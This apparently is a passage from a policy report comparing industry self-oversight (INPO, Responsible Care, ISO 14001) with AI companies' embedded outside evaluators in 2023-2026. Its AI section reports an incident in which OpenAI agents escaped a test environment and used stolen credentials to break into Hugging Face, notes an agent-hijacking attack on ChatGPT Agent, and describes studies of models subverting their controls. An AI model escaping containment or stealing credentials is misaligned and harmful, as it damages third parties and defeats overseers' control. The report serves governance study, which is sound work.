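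An exchange is safer when what each side gives is equally easy or hard to take back. Iran's exchange of stored centrifuges for suspended sanctions was a fair match because each side could return to where it had started. Ukraine's exchange of warheads for fuel was also a fair match because neither Ukraine nor Russia could undo a delivery. But Ukraine also gave up the warheads permanently in return for a promise that Russia could break at any time, which was a mistake if Ukraine had a real choice.

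Access to Iran's remaining uranium raises the same difficulty. Iran could again remove the agency's cameras and seals, but inspectors would still know where they had found the material. Iran could move the uranium, though satellites might see the trucks. This may be one reason Iran wants a final agreement before inspections, while the United States wants inspections first.

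## Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island and chemical makers after Bhopal

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, American nuclear utilities had set up a body to inspect their plants. In December 1984 gas from a pesticide factory killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. American chemical makers responded with a safety code, but for more than fifteen years each company reported on itself. Firms in both industries feared lawsuits, new laws and the next accident at someone else's plant, so the two responses are useful to compare.

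### What a firm has to fear

Inspection can expose a firm to lawsuits and leaks of its secrets, but confidentiality rules or a safe harbour can protect it from both. Under a 1995 policy, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency waives much of the penalty for violations that a company finds in its own audits, reports promptly and corrects.

A firm faces other dangers whether or not it lets anyone in. It may have an accident and owe damages, or a competitor's accident may lead the government to tighten the rules for everybody. Liability caps and ordinary accident insurance reduce the first danger, so they count as material benefits. The best protection against the second is shared oversight itself, because it can force the competitor to be careful. In the acceptance rule, this protection is part of S, the gain from the arrangement. A firm that joins a working safety scheme may be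 safer from the start, unlike the guerrillas in Rhodesia, who made themselves less safe by entering the camps.

Barnett and King (2008) found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one American chemical company harmed others in the industry, and that this harm shrank after the industry adopted its safety code. Firms therefore had a reason to want a code even if they thought their own plants were safe.

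But each firm would also rather let the others pay for safety. In a hypothetical industry of 50 firms, suppose a disaster anywhere costs every firm 1,000. Each careless firm adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, and being careful costs 5 a year. A firm that is careful on its own spends 5 to save itself 1 a year on average. If all 50 are careful, each spends 5 and saves 50. A penalty of a little over 4 would keep every firm careful if inspectors always caught careless firms. If they caught only three in ten, the penalty would have to be more than 13, and without inspections no penalty would work.

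### How INPO inspects its members

An industry committee on the Three Mile Island accident recommended the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a long-term answer to problems in running plants, according to an account published by the National Academies. The presidential commission on the accident, led by John Kemeny, wanted something similar. It believed that obeying government rules would not make plants safe and that the industry had to set and enforce its own standards, as Pate recalled in *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis*. Every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has been a member since INPO began.

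INPO describes its present methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026 by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. INPO visits each plant about every two years. The larger reviews involve 18 to 25 people, who watch crews handle simulated emergencies and examine maintenance, training, fire protection and management. Between visits, INPO staff follow each plant's operating data. Members' dues supply most of INPO's budget of about $110 million. Members also lend staff to INPO for up to two years at a time and were expected to provide some 650 people for shorter assignments in 2025. An engineer from one utility may therefore review a plant whose staff later help review her own.

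At the end of a visit, the team gives the utility's chief executive a score for the plant, from 1 to 5, that the public never sees. This practice grew out of a 1983 workshop for chief executives, for which INPO prepared indicators on every plant. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) defines a 5 as performance with a substantially reduced margin of safety and says that no plant had received one for over a decade.

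Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe how INPO changed an industry whose earlier safety practices he considered appalling. At the annual meeting of chief executives, INPO's president showed its latest scores on a screen, with each utility's name beside its score. An executive with a poor score sat among people who knew that his plant could ruin theirs, which is the shared exposure the book's title refers to. The meetings continue, and Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) reports that David Wright, then the NRC's chair, spoke at the one in November 2025.

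If embarrassment fails, INPO's chief executive can go to the member's chief executive, then to the member's board of directors, and finally suspend the company's membership. A board of mostly utility executives runs INPO. The utilities control it collectively, though none does alone, so it is less independent of its members than the IAEA is of the states it inspects.

Confidentiality is the main protection members receive. They may not share INPO's reports with outsiders or use them to gain a commercial advantage, and they must keep them out of lawsuits where possible. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's refusal to release reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. But if INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the utility has not reported it, INPO must make sure that the NRC finds out.

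Utilities also had little to lose from showing each other their plants. Most sold electricity in separate territories when INPO began, and they had far fewer secrets than a drug maker or an AI company. In 2011, the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling and noted that oil companies compete with one another and worry much more about disclosing their technology.

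In the early 1980s a typical nuclear plant produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 per cent, and most plants had no such shutdowns. The median is now above 93 per cent. These are INPO's own figures, and because every operator joined, there are no non-members to compare with. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) attributes a gain of about 10 per cent in plant performance to the sale and deregulation of reactors, which began in the late 1990s. This does not explain most of the earlier improvement, to which new NRC rules and growing experience both contributed.

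INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor. INPO teams and NRC inspectors had been visiting the plant for years while the cavity grew. INPO later called the case a defining moment for the industry and made every plant study it.

### The sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was the hardest test of peer pressure in INPO's first decade. INPO had repeatedly criticised the plant and complained to the company's senior executives, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered both reactors to shut down.

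INPO considered the company's recovery plan inadequate. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company, calling the operators' behaviour an embarrassment to the industry and the nation and holding the company's leadership responsible. The company's chief executive and its president both left soon afterwards.

Rees treats the case as evidence of INPO's power, and few trade bodies have helped to remove the head of a member company. But by the time the board acted, the plant had been closed for most of a year and the company had been paying for replacement electricity throughout. INPO's earlier warnings had come while the plant was still earning money. The NRC's order made the problem impossible to ignore, and INPO then persuaded the directors that the company's top executives were part of it.

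### Paying for another company's accident

The law also makes nuclear operators share liability for one another's accidents. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. The present rules, set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), have two layers. Each site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If damage exceeds that, operators across the country owe an equal share of the rest for each large reactor they run, up to about $158 million per reactor. A 5 per cent surcharge can raise this to $165.9 million. A company with ten large reactors could therefore owe almost $1.7 billion for an accident at another company's plant, though it would pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year.

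With 95 reactors in the pool, the two layers and the surcharge provide about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether to pay the remaining victims. Critics call the cap a subsidy. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public, while the American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that the pool pays victims faster and more reliably than ordinary lawsuits would.

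The blogger Devanney argues that this "suicide pact" produced INPO, because Three Mile Island made the operators realise that they were insuring each other. This is doubtful as an account of 1979. An operator then owed at most $5 million per reactor for someone else's accident, and Congress did not raise the figure to $63 million until 1988. The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs over Three Mile Island, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The first layer of insurance, then $140 million, easily covered this, so the other operators paid nothing.

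Pooled liability is a modest incentive even now. If the whole fleet has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that exhausts the pool, the expected cost is about $158,000 per reactor per year. By comparison, recovering from one simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, according to an INPO executive quoted in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). Operators had more to fear from politicians who might close their plants or stop new ones after another accident. The liability pool also did not cover cleanup and replacement power, which nearly bankrupted the owner of Three Mile Island.

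The liability cap does not explain INPO either. The industry still considers the cap essential for building new reactors, but operators had it for 22 years before INPO existed and did not have to join INPO to keep it. The cap is better evidence of why companies entered an industry under federal inspection.

Property insurance gave INPO more leverage. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began to require operators to insure against the cost of cleaning up their own sites, and the minimum is now $1.06 billion per site. Only one company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), sells this cover. NEIL's member utilities have told INPO to share their evaluation reports with the insurer, and INPO's findings affect what they pay. In 2007 INPO wrote that it had never needed to suspend a member, but that suspension would limit the utility's ability to get insurance.

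INPO cannot revoke a licence, but a utility it suspended might lose its insurance and so breach the terms of its licence. No utility has been suspended, so it isn't known whether NEIL would refuse cover. NEIL belongs to the utilities it insures, so largely the same companies would decide on both the suspension and the cover. The insurance still works as a conditional incentive of the kind described earlier, because members need it every year and a bad review can raise its price long before anyone mentions suspension.

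### A chemical code without inspectors

Union Carbide, the American company whose Indian subsidiary ran the Bhopal factory, had another leak in 1985 at a plant in West Virginia, which sent more than a hundred people to hospital. In 1986 Congress required factories to publish how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. The industry expected further laws. Canadian producers had already started a programme called Responsible Care, and in 1988 the American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made participation a condition of membership.

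Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution, handling chemicals safely and talking to people living near their plants. Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association, and no outsider checked the reports. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it is not known to have done so in those years.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the published release figures to test whether the promise made a difference. They covered some 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join. After joining, members cut their emissions, but more slowly than non-members did.

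The comparison has a weakness, because the companies that joined tended to be larger and better known, and some may already have made the easy cuts. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to deal with this by using outside factors that made a company more likely to join but should not have affected pollution at its plants directly. Their data covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Toxicity-weighted pollution was 15.9 per cent higher at plants whose owners took part than at comparable plants whose owners did not. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the difference amounts to three to four years of lost progress.

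It is harder to explain why an unchecked code would make pollution worse than why it might do nothing. Membership may have reassured regulators and neighbours, so companies faced less pressure and spent less on abatement. The apparent increase may also reflect an imperfect correction for self-selection. That correction assumes that the outside factors it uses have no effect of their own on pollution, which nobody can test fully.

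The same two economists reached a very different result on accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that participation reduced accidents by about 3 per 100 plants a year, or 69 per cent. An explosion is public and damages the whole industry's reputation, whereas a slow reduction in routine emissions attracts little notice, so members may have taken the code seriously where another firm's failure could hurt them. This explanation was proposed after the results were known, and a 69 per cent effect from a code without inspectors is large enough to need replication. Still, the finding counts against the view that Responsible Care was only public relations.

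The association, renamed the American Chemistry Council, later decided to require certification by outside auditors, with the first certificates due in 2005. A member must now show an auditor that it has a working system for managing health, safety and environmental risks. In the invented industry above, this raises the chance of detection from zero, so a penalty can begin to matter. But the auditors, whom the company chooses and pays, examine how it manages its risks and do not limit its emissions. The penalty is still the loss of membership, and most of the companies in King and Lenox's sample stayed in business without ever having been members.

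The data in these studies end in 1996 and 2001, so their results apply only to the years of self-reporting. They give reason to distrust oversight without inspection, but they cannot show whether certification solved the problem.

### A certificate for customers to see

ISO 14001 is an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization published in 1996. A facility that adopts it must identify its effects on the environment, set targets, commit to obeying the law, train its staff and review the results. An outside auditor can then certify the facility, and returns regularly to check that the system still works. The standard sets no limit on how much a factory may pollute, so two certified plants that make the same product can have very different emissions.

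Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash call such schemes "green clubs". In economics, a club good is something members share and outsiders can be kept from using, like a private swimming pool. Here the good is a reputation. Customers and officials cannot easily see how a factory is run, so they give some credit to any factory with the certificate. A manager who would not otherwise pay for environmental improvements may do so to get that credit.

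In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash tested whether certified facilities obeyed the law better, using data on more than 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. Because plants with good records might be more likely to seek certification, the researchers first estimated what led a facility to join and then used this estimate when comparing compliance. They also accounted for each facility's earlier record. They found that certified facilities complied better with government regulations than they would have without certification. A companion article, *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), used a similar method on more than 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than the rest.

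They called ISO 14001 a "weak sword" because it relies on outside audits alone. Facilities need not publish the audit findings, and the organization behind the standard does not punish those that fall short. Responsible Care had no outside audits in its first years. The contrast suggests that a modest check by outsiders can make a difference. But the two schemes also recruited different kinds of firm, and a manager who already plans to clean up a plant may seek the certificate as part of that plan. Statistical corrections remove this problem only to the extent that researchers can predict who joins.

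ISO 14001 is the clearest case here of oversight that firms accept for a benefit. An auditor who reads a factory's procedures in confidence exposes it to almost no danger (L is close to zero), so a small benefit (B) is enough. The benefit was sometimes more concrete than a good reputation. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to obtain certification, so the certificate gave those suppliers access to a market. A firm with more to fear from its auditors would have wanted more in return, but ISO 14001 provides no evidence of how much more.

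### What members stood to lose

| Scheme | Who checks | What a member can lose | Regulator's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | teams from INPO and other utilities | standing among its peers, cheaper insurance, possibly the cover it needs to operate | can shut a plant, and must hear of unreported violations |
| Responsible Care, self-reported | each company | membership of a trade association | none in enforcing the code |
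| Responsible Care, certified | outside auditors | membership of a trade association | none in enforcing the code |
| ISO 14001 | outside auditors | the certificate, and customers who insist on it | little, though some agencies have favoured certified plants |

INPO could hurt its members the most and had the closest ties to a regulator, so the table cannot separate the effects of the two. INPO also had only 27 members in 2007, few enough for their chief executives to know each other. Utilities had a material benefit, too, which INPO's admirers seldom mention. In the 1980s most of them could recover the cost of safety work from their customers, because state regulators set electricity prices to cover approved expenses. A chemical company that spent more than its competitors had no assurance of recovering the money.

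Utilities also had no practical way to leave INPO, whereas a chemical maker could leave its trade association and go on selling chemicals. A utility needed a federal licence to run a reactor, and it could not sell the plant's output under another name if the public turned against nuclear power.

### The regulator behind INPO

INPO worked in large part because the NRC could fine utilities and close their plants. At Peach Bottom, the utility's directors acted after the NRC had shut the reactors. The NRC also requires the insurance that gives INPO its leverage. It accepts accreditation by a board that INPO supports as a way of meeting its training rules, which gives utilities another reason to satisfy INPO's reviewers. In 2006 that board put 12 training programmes at two plants on probation, and both plants made expensive changes before it lifted the probation. Rees himself thought the background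 threat of NRC action made INPO's private warnings persuasive.

But the NRC already had the power to close plants before Three Mile Island, when, by Rees's account, safety practices were dreadful, so that power was not enough. The NRC did not always use it well afterwards, either. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that operators had not made, at 62 or more plants. The NRC had declared some of these problems "resolved" as early as 1978. A utility that only wanted to keep the regulator away could have done less than INPO asked of it.

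Federal agencies also regulated the chemical industry and could fine a company for illegal emissions or unsafe work, but they did not help enforce Responsible Care's codes, and neglecting a code did not draw their attention. The existence of a strong regulator seems to have mattered less than whether bad conduct in the private scheme could lead to trouble with it. INPO gave utilities a chance to correct faults in private, and those that failed to do so risked trouble with the NRC. In the acceptance rule, pressure from the NRC lowered W, the value of refusing, while INPO's confidentiality lowered L.

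At the White House's direction, the NRC is moving staff from oversight to licensing and plans to inspect plants less often. Its chair, Ho Nieh, defends many of the changes by pointing to the industry's own safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But the NRC may be relying on a body that draws much of its authority from the NRC itself.

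Companies that want to build new kinds of reactor are hesitating to join INPO. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme, only Natura Resources belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers in April 2026. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework before knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. This supports the objection, because Aalo's decision about INPO depends on what the regulator will demand.

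The Price-Anderson rules are also looser for these companies. A reactor that produces under 100 megawatts of electricity is outside the second layer of insurance, so its owner pays nothing for an accident at another company's plant. The owner's own liability is limited to $560 million, and the government pays any part of that the owner's insurance does not cover. For a plant with the maximum required cover of $74 million, the government's share could reach $486 million. This may change, because the Health Physics Society (HPS, 2026) lists the NRC's liability rules among those that a planned microreactor regulation would affect.

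The start-ups' reluctance supports only limited conclusions. Many have only designs so far, and INPO developed around large conventional plants whose staffing and training a small reactor may not need. INPO has signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and is talking to another five. The start-ups will also need insurance, and insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

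## AI companies and outside evaluators, 2023 to 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let people from four outside organisations examine its unreleased AI models, some of them in its own offices. The agreements were voluntary, with no regulator backing them as the NRC backs INPO. Outside assessors who work inside an AI company, with access to its staff, models and records, are called embedded evaluators. They can learn far more than the outsiders who used to test finished models for a few days before release. But OpenAI gave the four organisations much less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

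### Testing finished models

OpenAI let the nonprofit ARC Evals, which later became METR, test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, according to the model's system card. ARC Evals also tested Anthropic's first Claude model before its release that month. The UK government's AI Safety Institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said this strengthened the company's ability to find and reduce risks.

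OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the company gained from outside testing. The American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Its staff first thought that attackers could not use the flaws, but when they combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI listed stronger safeguards and wider adoption of AI among the results of such work. The company received expert help with a product it wanted to sell, and the testers were not going to build a competing one, so L in the acceptance rule was small and a modest B was enough.

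Private evaluators had a weaker position. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. According to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator can always refuse, but a refusal does the company little harm if it can release the model anyway. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

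The main weakness of these tests was that evaluators saw only the finished model, and more time would not have fixed that. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and evaluators cannot learn about these from the model alone.

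### The September pledges and the White House Accord

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on controlling the speed of AI development. He proposed embedded evaluators as a first step, followed by coordination within the industry and then between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Altman announced the same day that OpenAI would do the same, and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) interpreted these pledges as covering training, evaluation and deployment. Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI referred to the evaluators' "editorial independence".

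Anthropic made the first appointment, choosing the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, and that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluations. Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group, which promotes Anthropic's tools to other firms. Accenture could therefore lose that business as well as the evaluation contract if it published something damaging.

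A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report, which is true but doesn't address the joint business group.

Nonprofit evaluators also have ties to AI companies. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies the risk that people lose control of AI, says it takes no payment from AI companies. But it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close friends or partners at AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably met those they assess. INPO benefited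 from this overlap by borrowing reviewers from other nuclear utilities, but an AI company would see a reviewer from a competitor as a leak risk.

On 29 September President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised in the one-page document, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it does not specify how the reviews should work.

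This vagueness helped OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company said its new agreements supported its commitments under the Accord. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, found that claim plausible but noticed that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's pledge. The agreements could satisfy the Accord while providing much less than employee-like access.

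### What Apollo may see and publish

The terms of Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI are the best known. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether hard testing can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

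For this work, Apollo's researchers may read OpenAI's code and training data, see records of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and query checkpoints, the intermediate versions of a model saved during training. But their access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is hard to enforce, because Apollo cannot judge the reason for withholding a document it has never seen.

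The terms on interviews are even stricter. OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that any follow-up on confidential information must also go through the company. An employee therefore cannot quietly report a problem to Apollo. The UN observers in El Salvador, by contrast, could enter barracks without notice.

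Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three questions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this weakens its conclusions.

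The right to explain such limits, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency", could matter as much as the access. Suppose readers think a company's safeguards have a 60 per cent chance of working. If a thorough evaluator would find and report a serious fault eight times in ten, a clean report should raise their confidence to 88 per cent (60 in 68). If limited access means the evaluator would find the fault only three times in ten, a clean report should raise it to 68 per cent (60 in 88). Readers who mistake the second kind of evaluation for the first will overestimate the chance that the safeguards work by 20 percentage points. A company would gain most from narrow access that the public believed to be broad, and Apollo's right to describe its conditions makes this harder.

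### Less than an employee's access

By the evaluators' accounts, OpenAI did not deliver what Altman promised. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. METR had written in October that outside researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as employees who study similar questions. OpenAI's terms for METR were narrower than METR had proposed, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

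| Evaluator | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models subvert their controls | speaks only to employees whom OpenAI approves |
| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | starts with a single training run |
| Transluce | the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | cannot publish results on internal-only models |
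| Goodfire | the inner workings of models during training | works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack. She also said that evaluators learn from interviews what they have missed, and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Mowshowitz noted that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers an evaluator's main task. The access an employee has would be most useful for checking this, because a company's habits show up more in its messages and meetings than in its models.

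OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said it was giving them deep access to some of the most sensitive tools its researchers use. OpenAI's terms with Transluce offer some support for the idea of a first stage. Transluce has six weeks from early December, takes no payment, and can publicly list any access that OpenAI refused it. The two also plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

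Apollo seems to have become more critical of the pilot. In November it called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. By early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding. An evaluator that accepts poor terms in the hope of better ones later takes a similar risk to a state that disarms for future payments, because the company already has the announcement it wanted.

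### Trade secrets and the fight over publication

The companies' main stated fear is that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. As recently as 5 October both wanted strict editorial control, weeks after their leaders had promised the opposite. The parties also discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

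Both companies disputed part of this. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports and only removes confidential information. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October, so the companies may have made concessions within days.

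AI companies also face the transparency-security trade-off, in a commercial form. A description of how a company trains its models may show why they misbehave, but it may also help a competitor build better ones. Coe and Vaynman's neutral inspector, who reports only whether a party has complied, would work poorly here because nobody has agreed on the rules an AI model must meet. Without agreed rules, readers need the evidence to decide whether they agree with the evaluator.

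Transluce's agreement with OpenAI comes closest to such a remedy. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and publish a version that OpenAI has had a chance to redact. It can also take disputes over access to the same committee. This protects OpenAI's secrets while letting someone outside its management read the full report. But because the committee is part of the foundation's board, it would be a weak judge if a finding threatened the company's future.

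Publication terms have improved since the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each had a researcher inside OpenAI examining its monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary. The two nonprofits could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Apollo and Transluce can now at least tell readers that OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions.

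Evaluators may also censor themselves. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but needed six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the evaluators pointed out gaps. They changed the emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said OpenAI's redactions removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that, in deciding what to write, they had considered the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. The UN faced the same problem in Congo, where it hesitated to challenge a president who could expel its mission.

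### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

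OpenAI gave a different account. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI also said that the misconduct went further than sharing information with an outside firm. It did not explain what else they had done, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished a leak or used one as a pretext.

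The three wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, asking the company to keep working with outside researchers. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni feared the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, and in November it signed an agreement with METR. But Korbak concluded from its terms that Altman's pledge had been "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

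Whichever account is right, the episode affects how well embedded evaluation can work, because evaluators whom the company admits still depend on what individual employees choose to tell them. An employee gains little from a candid interview and may fear losing a very well-paid job, so L is large for the employee even when it is small for the company. The researchers warned in their letter that the dismissals had already discouraged former colleagues from speaking freely. A firm rule against retaliation would give employees a security guarantee if someone other than OpenAI enforced it.

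### Stated and likely motives

The companies have explained some of their reasons for accepting evaluators, and observers have guessed at others from the timing.

| Motive | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Better safeguards | statements by Anthropic and OpenAI on government testing | documented |
| Wider adoption of AI | OpenAI's account of that testing | documented |
| Public confidence | OpenAI's statement that public reports give people a clearer view of how companies manage risk | documented |
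| Keeping the promise made in the Accord | OpenAI's announcement in November | documented |
| Preparing for a stock listing | both companies may soon sell shares to the public | inferred |
| Milder regulation | the Accord came in the middle of a debate over new rules | inferred |
| A better position in court | California sued OpenAI in the week of the agreements | inferred |

"Documented" means only that a company has given the reason in public. Companies prefer to announce motives that sound good, so the inferred motives may have mattered more. Both pledges followed the Hugging Face attack and months of public alarm, which also suggests pressure. ITPro interpreted OpenAI's reference to the Accord as an admission that politics had forced it to act, but Mowshowitz, who is critical of the company's terms, wrote that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

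A stock listing would give the companies more reason to want respected evaluators, and also more reason to want control over what those evaluators publish and when. Investors might pay more for a company with a clean outside report, but a bad report just before a listing could cost it billions. Reuters describes the companies as seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major listings. Anthropic and OpenAI acted in line with both motives in October, though no public evidence shows that a listing was the reason.

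The evidence that companies accept outside evaluation to avoid regulation is mixed. NPR took the Accord as a sign that the government would not regulate for now, which suits companies that would rather choose their own evaluators. But Anthropic had argued after the Paris AI summit that governments need to enforce openness about companies' safety plans and make it easier for third parties to measure the risks. It would have had little reason to ask for this if it wanted voluntary evaluation only as a substitute for law.

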